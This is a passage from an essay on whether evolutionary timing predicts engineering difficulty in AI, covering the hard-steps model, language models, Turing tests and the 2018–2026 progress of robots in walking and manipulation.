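The recency of language is no evidence that it was an easy step. Observers necessarily come after the last hard step and may well come soon after it, so if language was that step, it would be recent however improbable it had been. The relevant measure is how long the prerequisites had been in place before language appeared, though the table is easy to misread as evidence about the age of language itself. That length of time depends greatly on the starting point.

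Hanson considered two starting points much earlier than the chimpanzee split. Brain size relative to body size has grown fairly steadily in both mammals and birds since the mass extinction about 65 million years ago. If the growth of large brains depended on a hard step, he reasoned, that step must have happened at least 300 million years ago, in or before the common ancestor of the two groups. Alternatively, mammals but not birds might have acquired some potential for language that they could not use until their brains were big enough. In either case, the improbable event came long before anyone spoke, and our ancestors only developed what they already had over the last few million years. The short interval between apes and speakers would then be compatible with a very hard step.

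The percentages also assume that steps are never undone. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo earlier progress. If the prerequisites for a step are likely to disappear, the step has to come quickly or not at all. Suppose that language required a lineage of large-brained, sociable apes, and that such lineages typically die out after about 10 million years. Wherever language did evolve, it would have taken an average of about 10 million years from the lineage's appearance, even if it was nearly impossible. It would have taken less than 6 million years in about 45% of those cases, instead of 0.4%.

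Shulman and Bostrom considered a similar objection and thought that plausible rates of catastrophe made it much weaker. But they had in mind disasters such as asteroid strikes, and the extinction of one small group of apes is much more common. For abilities that depended on a single vulnerable lineage, a step's short duration is probably much weaker evidence that it was easy than the simple model implies.

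Image-forming eyes appeared 60 to 73 million years after the first nervous systems, which also looks rather quick for a hard step. A hard step would have about a 4% to 5% chance of happening that quickly. If neither eyes nor language was hard, their durations carry some information about difficulty, as durations did for the two easiest locks, but one observation of each is very little evidence. When two exponential waits have the same average, there is a one in eight chance that the first will be at least seven times as long as the second. Brooks's ranking could therefore easily be luck if the ratio between eyes and language is about seven, the smallest consistent with the dates, but luck is a poor explanation if the ratio is about 700, the largest.

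### At most one hard step since the apes

Shulman and Bostrom concluded with high confidence that no more than one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which bears directly on language. Their reasoning is that hard steps fall at random points across a planet's whole history. If the last of four hard steps was completed around now, the other three fell at random in the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the final 6 million is about 0.4%. Shulman extended the limit of one hard step to the whole period since the first primates, and Hanson extended it to the last 100 million years. On the same assumptions, the chance of a second hard step in the last 100 million years is about 6.5%, although it rises with the total number of hard steps.

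This limits the number of hard steps, but not the difficulty of the one step it permits. Carter's own two candidates in 1983 were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* interprets the second as the appearance of human-level abilities such as language. So the hard-steps model allows for either no difficult step after the chimpanzee split or a single astronomically unlikely one. Brooks's claim that language is simple depends on there having been none.

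Shulman thought the limit mattered for AI. Many of the hard steps in human ancestry, such as the origin of multicellular life, are irrelevant to people who already have computers. If few or none of the hard steps came shortly before humans, engineers who had built a machine with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee might get little warning before one with the abilities of a person. Shulman seems to have assumed, in line with the prerequisite claim, that machines would reach the animals' level first.

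### What evolved more than once

Observers need each of their prerequisites to have evolved once, but not a second time or in animals outside their ancestry. Repeated evolution therefore avoids much of the selection effect, and Shulman and Bostrom use it to test how improbable it was for capable animal brains to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and most of its descendants, including earthworms, never became clever. Octopuses, however, evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors split from those of mammals about 300 million years ago, reached a comparable level of intelligence with a different kind of brain. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food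 out of a tube, without being trained to do so. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, are a third case of intelligence evolving separately.

Moravec had relied on the octopus in 1976 without considering what observers were bound to find. Even allowing for that selection effect, his example is good evidence that no very hard step lay between simple nervous systems and animals that learn and use tools, because it would be remarkable for several separate lines to have crossed such a step on one planet. Eyes are a stronger example, since image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times. The biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that their evolution was "not at all improbable".

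The intelligence of these animals could still depend on something improbable that they all inherited. They got their nervous systems from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom treat the nervous system as having evolved only once and say it might have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. All animals with eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, including *PAX6*, which their common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of that ancestor may have made intelligence possible in its descendants without having any visible effect for hundreds of millions of years. Octopus brains might also resemble chess programs, which beat people by methods that are of little use for anything else. In that case, we could learn little from their evolution about how improbable human intelligence was.

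These caveats give little support to the idea that seeing and moving were unlikely to evolve. An octopus sees, chases prey and manipulates objects, whatever the limits of its thinking. Luck in a shared ancestor could show at most that nervous systems were unlikely to evolve. Once nervous systems existed, natural selection seems to have readily produced sensorimotor competence.

### Likely for evolution, hard for engineers

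Engineers have struggled to make robots move well, from Moravec's cart to the household robots of the 2020s. So an ability can be likely to evolve but difficult to engineer. Shulman also lists things that are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern people, namely fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Engineers can plan ahead and use theory to skip intermediate stages that natural selection has to pass through.

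The duration rule would have a problem even if the duration of a step measured its improbability perfectly. The rule's second inference, from improbability to engineering difficulty, fails most clearly for sensorimotor competence. In their reconstruction of the evolutionary argument for AI, Shulman and Bostrom state this inference as a separate premise, that if human intelligence was not hard to evolve, it will not be extremely difficult to engineer. They say that this premise needs support from outside evolutionary history, such as a record of engineers solving problems of the relevant kind.

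Part of the explanation may be the scale on which evolution searches. An outcome can be nearly certain because an enormous number of animals lived and died before evolution reached it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the process. They estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶.

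Engineers could skip much of that search, because a great deal of natural selection acts on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would shrink the search by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Engineers can also avoid the search altogether by designing something directly or copying what already exists. So although the calculation shows why a laboratory with one robot and a few years' funding can take little comfort from "evolution did this 40 times", it doesn't measure how hard vision or intelligence is to build.

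The number of times an ability evolved may be a better guide to its evolutionary improbability than the number of years it took, because the count avoids some of the bias that distorts durations. By that count, sight and movement were clearly among the likely outcomes. But an engineer who used it as a forecast would have expected robots with good eyes and hands long ago. Brooks was right that these abilities would be hard to build, though he also assumed, without saying so, that they had been hard for evolution to produce. If "hard" means improbable, that assumption looks false. He might reply that he meant only that they took a long time and a lot of selection. This is a fair defence, but nobody knows what share of that time and selection went into sight or movement.

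### If the steps waited for the planet

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence normally evolves quickly because he found it hard to think of a reason why humans evolved so late. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans came late because each major innovation had to wait until the environment permitted it. On their account, each innovation then followed fairly reliably.

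Their main example is oxygen. Earth's air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the planet's history. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 420 to 400 million years ago. If these limits are right, Earth could not have supported humans for the first 91% of its history, however quickly their ancestors evolved. Carter's coincidence would then have a geological explanation, because Earth became habitable for humans only late in its life.

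Defenders of hard steps usually point out that each important innovation seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that this may be an illusion. Biologists long believed that the ancestors of algae and plants were the only complex cells to turn a captured bacterium into a structure for photosynthesis. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice. A successful innovator can also prevent others from making the same innovation by occupying the available space. Humans may have done this to Neanderthals and other relatives, and whether language's single known origin shows that it was improbable is still an open question in biology.

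Mills and colleagues claim only to offer an alternative to Carter's argument that astronomers could test, not to have refuted him. If they are right, planets like Earth should commonly develop oxygen-rich air once they are old enough, whereas such planets should be rare if one of the biological steps leading to oxygen was hard. The final version of their paper appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2025, and astronomers have not yet observed enough distant atmospheres to settle the matter.

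Hanson answered the preprint in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He accepted that any particular innovation might have waited for oxygen or something similar, but objected that a series of environmental delays would produce the observed timing only by chance. The great innovations seem to be spaced fairly evenly, with gaps about as long as the time Earth has left, as his model predicts. Watson, in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), adds that hard steps give the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of other civilisations.

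The argument from even spacing is weaker than it looks. The model makes the average durations equal, but Hanson found that individual durations vary widely, with a standard deviation of at least 76% of the mean. The five candidates that Mills and colleagues collected from the literature, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are on average 0.84 billion years apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, which is more regular than the model predicts. Researchers have also picked candidates partly because they were well spaced, so the regularity may be partly a result of that selection. The match with Earth's remaining time is a better argument, though it depends on climate forecasts that have changed several times since 1983.

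The dispute matters for the duration rule because what a step's duration measures depends on which side is right. If a step needed only random search and was easy, its duration reflects how improbable it was. If it was hard, its duration reflects the length of the habitable window and the number of other hard steps. If it couldn't happen until conditions on the planet changed, its duration reflects how long those changes took. For example, photosynthesis could fill the air with oxygen only after iron in the oceans had absorbed the early supply. An innovation that would have taken a thousand generations under the right conditions could then appear to have taken a billion years.

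Oxygen would affect the two sides of Brooks's comparison differently. Animals evolved while oxygen was rising, and geologists still disagree about how much low oxygen held them back. If it delayed large, active, sighted animals, it accounts for some of the 60 to 73 million years between the first nervous systems and image-forming eyes. It cannot have delayed language in the same way, because the atmosphere had been suitable for humans for about 400 million years before anyone spoke. Part of the gap between the two durations would then reflect Cambrian oxygen levels rather than which ability was harder to produce.

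## 2012 to 2023: fluent language arrives without a body

The dates when AI reached each ability are firmer than dates from fossils, but they depend just as much on how we define the ability. The usual milestones are these:

| Ability | Date | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | A program beats the world champion in a match under tournament rules |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 to 2015 | A program makes fewer errors than a trained person on a standard test |
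| Fluent short texts | 2020 | Readers can barely tell a program's news articles from real ones |
| Fluent conversation | 2023 to 2025 | Judges in a text chat take a program for a person about as often as they do a real person |

Deep Blue met the chess criterion in May 1997, when it beat Kasparov 3½–2½. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before.

The standard test of object recognition was the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010. Programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then had to name the object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. They got five guesses per photograph and failed only if all five were wrong. The best error rate before 2012 was 25.8%. That year, a neural network called AlexNet cut it to 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up, and by 2014 nearly all entrants used similar methods, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary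 Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, against 5.1% for a person.

The person was a single annotator, who had practised on the categories before labelling 1,500 photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that a second annotator got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample, where the best program of 2014 got 5.8% wrong. The same paper puts an "optimistic" human error rate at 2.4%. Judging by the results in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), no winning program did better than that until 2017. Machines therefore overtook people somewhere between 2014 and 2017, depending on which person they are compared with.

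Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. Programs were good at telling apart 120 kinds of dog, which most people never learn to do, but they still made mistakes on everyday objects that people recognize easily. The test also measured vocabulary, because its categories were English nouns, so an octopus would score nothing even though it sees well.

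Even so, machines could name what was in a photograph several years before they could write a convincing page, so AI did not simply gain abilities in the reverse of the order in which they evolved. This is a problem for the duration rule, which ranks language as easier than vision. A defender of the rule could reply that naming objects is a small part of seeing, and that machines are still poor at understanding space. If vision includes spatial understanding, machines have not yet mastered it, and the order is consistent with the rule.

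The order of these advances does not support the prerequisite claim either. Language researchers adopted methods from computer vision, such as training large neural networks on graphics processors, but the first fluent language models could not process images.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first of these models to pass for human in short texts. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), about 80 Americans read news articles of around 200 words and judged whether a person or the model had written them. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but 86% of the time when the machine text was deliberately bad. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators were right 49.9% of the time about text from GPT-3, compared with 57.9% for GPT-2, the previous model. But GPT-3 still contradicted itself in longer passages, and passing for human in conversation took a few more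 years. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that in 2023, judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of Turing test games, compared with 66% for real people.

### How predicting the next word produces language

Engineers first split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty. Averaged over a text of N tokens, the penalty is

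L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token wᵢ after reading all the tokens before it. If the network gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is 1 bit. If it gave it one in a thousand, the penalty is about 10 bits. The program then slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the network, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, in whichever direction would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to label the nouns or supply a dictionary, because the text itself contains the right answers.

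Learning grammar reduces the penalty. In "The key that opens both doors is rusty", the word just before the verb is plural, so a network that used only neighbouring words would predict "are". To predict "is", a network has to connect the verb with "key", five words earlier. Text contains many sentences like this, with different words each time, so a network does better by learning the general pattern than by memorising examples.

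Learning what words mean also improves the network's predictions, at least for the part of meaning that shows in how people use words. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. "Tea" and "coffee" both come after "a cup of", and both can go cold or keep someone awake. If the two words have similar numbers, whatever the network learns about one improves its predictions about the other. The numbers also need to differ somewhat, since tea has leaves and coffee has beans. Over many words, these similarities and differences can reproduce some of the structure of the physical world. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites earlier work that used text alone to recover part of the way people perceive colours. People born blind also learn a good deal about colour from language.

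Factual knowledge helps for the same reason. A network can predict the end of "The Danube flows into the" only if it has stored something about the Danube. A program also needs such knowledge to read Pinker's "Time flies like an arrow" correctly, and programmers had been trying to write that knowledge down by hand. A network trained to predict text learns much of it from the text, because people who write about arrows and flies mention what they do.

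GPT-3 could also use words that were new to it. Given an invented verb, "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed at each other" and then went out for ice cream. The form "screeghed" is slightly odd, but the model had inferred that the verb needed a past tense.

A model trained only to predict text learns to continue it, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Developers then trained their models further on example answers and on people's ratings of answers. This produced the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 without requiring a camera or a limb at any stage.

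This explains why better prediction requires grammar, meaning and knowledge, but not why networks learn them so well. *Language writ large* suggests that some of the coherence may come from constraints within human language that become visible only at a very large scale. Scale clearly mattered in the GPT-3 experiment, where readers identified articles by the smallest model as machine-written 76% of the time, but this fell to 52% with larger models trained in the same way.

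### What researchers expected in 2021

Few people expected this to lead to good conversation as soon as it did. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finished *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) about a year after GPT-3 appeared. Following Minsky, she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking along a crowded pavement. She listed translation, chess and difficult mathematics among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy. Like Brooks and Pinker, she therefore put language on both sides of the paradox.

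Mitchell's example of a game much harder for AI than Go was charades, in which a player silently acts out a phrase for others to guess. She took the example from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who noted that the game requires acting, language and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think and intend). She considered these abilities "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today".

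That was a fair description of 2021, but AI has since progressed at different rates on these three abilities. Models acquired the language within about two years. Acting a phrase out still takes an expressive body, and robots have been slower to improve. The evidence on theory of mind is good but indirect. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding that psychologists had written to test theory of mind. People and GPT models answered questions about the stories, and more than 3,800 human judges tried to tell the answers apart. On a scale where zero means guessing, the judges' ability to pick out the human answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5.

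The judges still did slightly better than chance, and a simple statistical program could tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. But the program relied on features like punctuation and typing errors, which have little to do with understanding a lie. The experiment measured how human the answers seemed, and an answer can be correct without seeming human.

Mitchell also warned that machines could score well on tests of "reading comprehension" by exploiting statistical shortcuts. A conversational test in which the judge can ask anything is much harder to pass that way.

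### Turing tests since 2023

Jones and Bergen ran the most careful such experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A judge held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen gave some of the models only a basic instruction and told others to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang.

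| Program | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple rule-based program of the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

If judges could not tell a program from a person, the program would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher, so judges found it more convincing than the people it competed with. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not just guessing. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a later experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, in which judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

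The persona made an enormous difference, but the results for GPT-4o suggest this was not because the models were bad at language. GPT-4o wrote far better than ELIZA but did no better in the game. Judges tended to take small spelling mistakes or gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, so a model could lose by writing too well. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said that the test is now increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Failing it because of good spelling hardly matters for the prerequisite claim, which is about whether a machine can use language at all.

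Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish and asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as human. They expected it to fail, because there is much less text in Finnish than in English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, judges who are right about two-thirds of the time on average could still have produced this result. The judges did worst when they took slang as a sign of a human.

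Some judges asked about the body and the senses, which should be a weak point for a machine that has neither. Judges who relied on these questions did no better than chance, though they did so in only 14 rounds. An earlier test among rock climbers had the opposite result. Segersven and Henttonen describe a model that reproduced the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

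Speech is also harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges who listened to spoken dialogues classified about 73% of them correctly. People spoke for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote, so a text chat tests only part of the language ability that evolved.

### What text leaves out

GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, and its developers noted that it had no experience of video or physical interaction. Later research has tried to measure what a model lacks without that experience.

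Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales covered emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine, and others covered how much people experience it through a sense such as smell or by moving a body part such as the torso. A model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first kind of scale, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, accounted for all six matches on the senses and movement. Gemini had also learned from images but had no matches there, so images are not the whole explanation. The models date from about 2023, and newer ones may do better.

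The gap may also be easier to close than it looks. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on people's sensory and movement ratings of words. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among concepts and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model gained no senses. Either the model already had much of the information but could not express it as ratings, or the ratings supplied information missing from ordinary text. Training on the same kind of information presented as questions and answers helped far less, which suggests that some of the improvement came from learning the rating task.

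Spatial reasoning is a clearer weakness. On the tests in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 87.8% and GPT-5.4, the best model that answered in text, scored 61.0%. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could predict how a scene would change, and all of them, including the newer GPT-5.6-Luna, did much worse than people. Models specially trained in spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, compared with 25.9% for guessing.

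These models had learned from millions of pictures as well as from text, but they still lacked a human grasp of space. They may have needed to move around, as Brooks thought, or their training may have rewarded the wrong things. Problems stated only in words are a poor way to find out. When *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) gave such problems to models and to native speakers of eight languages, both failed at the same level of difficulty, where the people scored zero despite having bodies.

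### The verdict on the prerequisite claim

GPT-3 wrote fluently although it could neither see nor move. Brooks's claim that intelligence must be built on perception and movement is therefore false for language. Turing's 1948 doubt that a machine could learn languages without sense organs and locomotion was also wrong.

One could resist this by denying that the models really use language. People connect the word "apple" with apples they have seen and eaten, and philosophers call this connection grounding. *Language writ large* holds that language models lack it completely. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that whether meaning requires grounding is still an open question. But a defender of Brooks who relies on this argument has changed the claim from a prediction about what engineers would be able to build to a claim about what the word "meaning" should cover. Brooks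 himself wrote of "true intelligence", and whether a machine that began with language lacks something essential to that is a separate dispute.

A better reply is that the models learned from text written by people who could see, walk and handle things, and that this text reflects what those people learned by doing so. According to Xu and colleagues, some researchers describe language as a surrogate "body" for the models. On this view, the models met the prerequisite indirectly.

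Language may still have depended on perception and action to evolve, even though language models learned it from text. Without creatures that perceived and acted, there would probably have been nothing to write about and no text to learn from. Language models are therefore weak evidence about whether language could have evolved in animals that could not move or sense their surroundings. To test that, researchers would need machines that developed a language among themselves without any human text.

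But accepting this reply means giving up Brooks's advice to engineers to start with simple creatures. If engineers can get the results of having a body from written text, they can skip building the body. The reply may also be too broad. People with bodies invented chess and wrote Deep Blue's program, so Deep Blue met the prerequisite indirectly too, as would any machine people could build.

The reply is more useful as a prediction of where language models should be weak. Text carries only the experience that people bother to put into words. They write at length about grief and money, but seldom about how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato, because readers already know that from experience. A machine that learned from text should therefore be good at subjects like grief and money and worst at movement, which is roughly the pattern in the word ratings.

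## 2018 to 2026: robots walk well before they handle objects well

In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres almost a second faster than any person ever has. Three weeks later Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced that its machines could tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in unfamiliar homes, with a 56% success rate. Running and folding towels both require a body and sensorimotor competence, so neither requirement explains why running came so much sooner. Comparing the two also tests the duration rule without involving language.

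### Learning to walk in a simulator

Engineers used to write the rules for a robot's gait by hand. Since about 2018 they have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. A real robot would wear out long before it had practised enough, so most of the practice happens in a physics simulator.

Many times a second, the network receives the robot's joint angles, its tilt and the speed it is supposed to reach, and outputs a target position for every joint. The simulator works out what happens next. A program then awards points for moving at the right speed and deducts them for falling or wasting energy. It adjusts the network so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The aim is to maximise

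J = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less, and E is the average over many runs.

A network that has practised in only one simulated world often fails on a real robot, because it has learned to rely on details that the simulator gets wrong. Engineers address this with domain randomisation. For each run, they draw new random values for whatever they are unsure of, such as the friction of the floor, the weight of the body or the delay before a motor responds, and they may also shove the simulated robot. The average J then covers thousands of slightly different worlds, and a gait that depends on one exact value of friction scores badly. If the real world falls within the range, the robot should be able to walk there without further practice.

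Jie Tan and colleagues at Google got a small four-legged robot to trot and gallop this way in 2018. The following year, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich used the same approach on ANYmal, a robot the size of a large dog, in "Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots" (2019). ANYmal's motors act through springs, which are hard to describe with equations. The team therefore measured the real joints, trained a separate network to predict the forces the joints would produce, and put that network into the simulator. After this training, the real ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres a second, 25% faster than its previous record. It could also get up after falling in awkward positions.

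Companies now use the same method for humanoids. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company trained its balance controller entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel randomised environments, then transferred it directly to real robots.

### Running and driving in 2026

Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids shows how quickly robots have improved at running. At the first race, in April 2025, six teams finished, all in more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the robots throughout. A year later the winner took 50 minutes and 26 seconds and navigated by itself, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Nearly 40% of the robots could run without remote control. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Honor, a Chinese phone company, made the winning robot, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins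 Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The course had slopes, narrow sections and turns of nearly 90 degrees, but the robots had help that human runners don't get. Teams could swap batteries in under ten seconds, and some cooled the joints with liquid.

A robot called Tiangong Ultra set the sprint record at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, running 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Robots also beat the men's records for 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the high jump, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*. The rules required full autonomy in most track events, though Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) leaves it unclear whether the 100 metres was an exception. A four-legged robot ran a marathon in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on a single battery charge, according to Krywko's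 *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*.

Speed on a prepared track is only one part of locomotion. The day before the final, a robot finished in 8.86 seconds, hit the padded barrier behind the line and fell over with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the time a milestone in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). But he thought that stopping safely, noticing unexpected obstacles and recovering from mistakes were harder for robots, and more useful.

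Self-driving cars have to do some of this every day, and they are the clearest case of machine perception and movement in public use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. The company calculates that they had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from average human drivers over the same distance. By the same comparison, crashes causing any injury were 82% less common, and crashes injuring pedestrians were 93% less common.

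Waymo did this analysis itself. Police do not hear about every crash involving human drivers, so the company raises its estimate of human injury crashes to account for this. It doesn't do so for serious injuries, which if anything makes the 95% figure conservative. The human benchmark leaves out motorways, so the comparison covers only ordinary streets where Waymo operates. Within those limits, small errors in the benchmark cannot explain a difference this large.

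Driving is a cultural invention, like chess, but it draws on the ancient ability to move among other moving things without hitting them. A household robot has to touch things to do its job, while a car has to avoid touching anything but the road.

### How a robot learns to use its hands

Robots handled objects long before they walked well. Factory arms date from the 1960s, and about five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, as Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Many of them repeat a fixed movement on identical parts that arrive in the same place each time. Dexterous manipulation, by contrast, means handling varied objects. Most recent attempts at it use vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take images and instructions and output robot movements.

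Such a model usually begins as a network trained on images and text from the web, which already recognises a mug and understands "put the mug in the sink". Engineers then collect demonstrations, typically by steering a robot's arms through the task by remote control. Many times a second, a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the operator's command. The network sees the images, the joint positions and the instruction, and training adjusts it until its output is close to what the operator did. In the simplest version, the penalty is

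L = (1/N) Σ ‖aᵢ − f(oᵢ, c)‖²,

where aᵢ is the operator's movement at recorded moment i, oᵢ is what the robot sensed at that moment, c is the instruction and f is the network's output.

This penalty works badly when there are several good ways to do something. If half the operators reached round a bottle from the left and half from the right, the output with the lowest penalty is the average of the two, which would hit the bottle. Many newer models therefore learn to generate one of the plausible movements instead of their average. The model usually plans a short burst of movement, the robot carries out part of it, and the model plans again from new camera images.

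Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) represented movements as tokens and predicted them much as a language model predicts words. Figure argues in *Helix* that this suits simple grippers but becomes unwieldy for a humanoid with many joints, and its own model outputs continuous commands. The later Helix 02 takes in images from the head and palms, touch signals from the fingertips and the position of the body, and controls every joint, including those in the fingers.

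Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, trained versions of its 2025 robot model, π0.5, without certain kinds of data to see what each contributed. When people asked for unfamiliar objects, the full model went for the right one 94% of the time. Without web images and text, this fell to 80%. With familiar kinds of objects, leaving out the web data only lowered the robot's task completion rate from 83% to 82%, but leaving out recordings of stationary robots in many different homes lowered it to 57%. So web data seems to help a robot work out which object a person wants much more than it helps the robot pick it up.

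Demonstrations rarely include the operator's worst mistakes, so a robot that slips can end up in a position its training didn't cover. Practice helps with this problem. Physical Intelligence reports that its next model, π0.6, more than doubled its hourly output on some of the hardest tasks after learning by reinforcement from its own attempts. The improved version made espresso drinks for a whole day.

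### The Robot Olympics

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of everyday challenges for robots, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events. Physical Intelligence attempted them that December and described the results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company trained its π0.6 model further on demonstrations of each task. Most tasks required less than nine hours of data, and turning a sock inside out required about eight.

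| Event | Gold-medal task | What the robot managed |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way and hang it up | Silver, for turning a sock inside out; its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve |
| Tools | Use a key | Gold, though it picked the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person |
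| Fingertips | Peel an orange | Silver, for picking up mock dog mess with a bag; it peeled the orange only with a tool, against the rules |
| Wet and slippery | Clean a greasy pan with water and a sponge | Gold |

The robot also made a peanut butter sandwich, which the company considered harder than using the key because the robot had to scoop and spread with the right force. A medal meant that the robot could do a task, though not necessarily every time. Its average success rate was 52%, and on average it got 72% of the way through a task.

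This is a better test than the usual company video because someone else chose the challenges, but Physical Intelligence still ran and judged it. The most informative result came from an ordinary vision-language model that received the same further training but had never learned from robots before. It completed none of the tasks and got only 9% of the way on average. Nine hours of demonstrations were enough only for a model that had already learned a good deal about movement. The robot could not do two of the five gold tasks because of its gripper, not its software, so the engineering difficulty of abilities like these includes building a good enough hand.

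### In unfamiliar homes

Robots do far better in places they have trained in. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, told Xinhua that a model with enough data can succeed almost every time in a controlled setting, but its performance can fall sharply when the object or surroundings change.

Figure probably ran the largest published test of robots in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and ran a new model, Helix 2.5, in all of them. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, by 腾讯科技 (Tencent's technology desk), describes the rules. Depending on the chore, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold the towels completely and put them in a basket, or straighten the pillows and the quilt. There was no partial credit, and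 any safety intervention by a person counted as failure.

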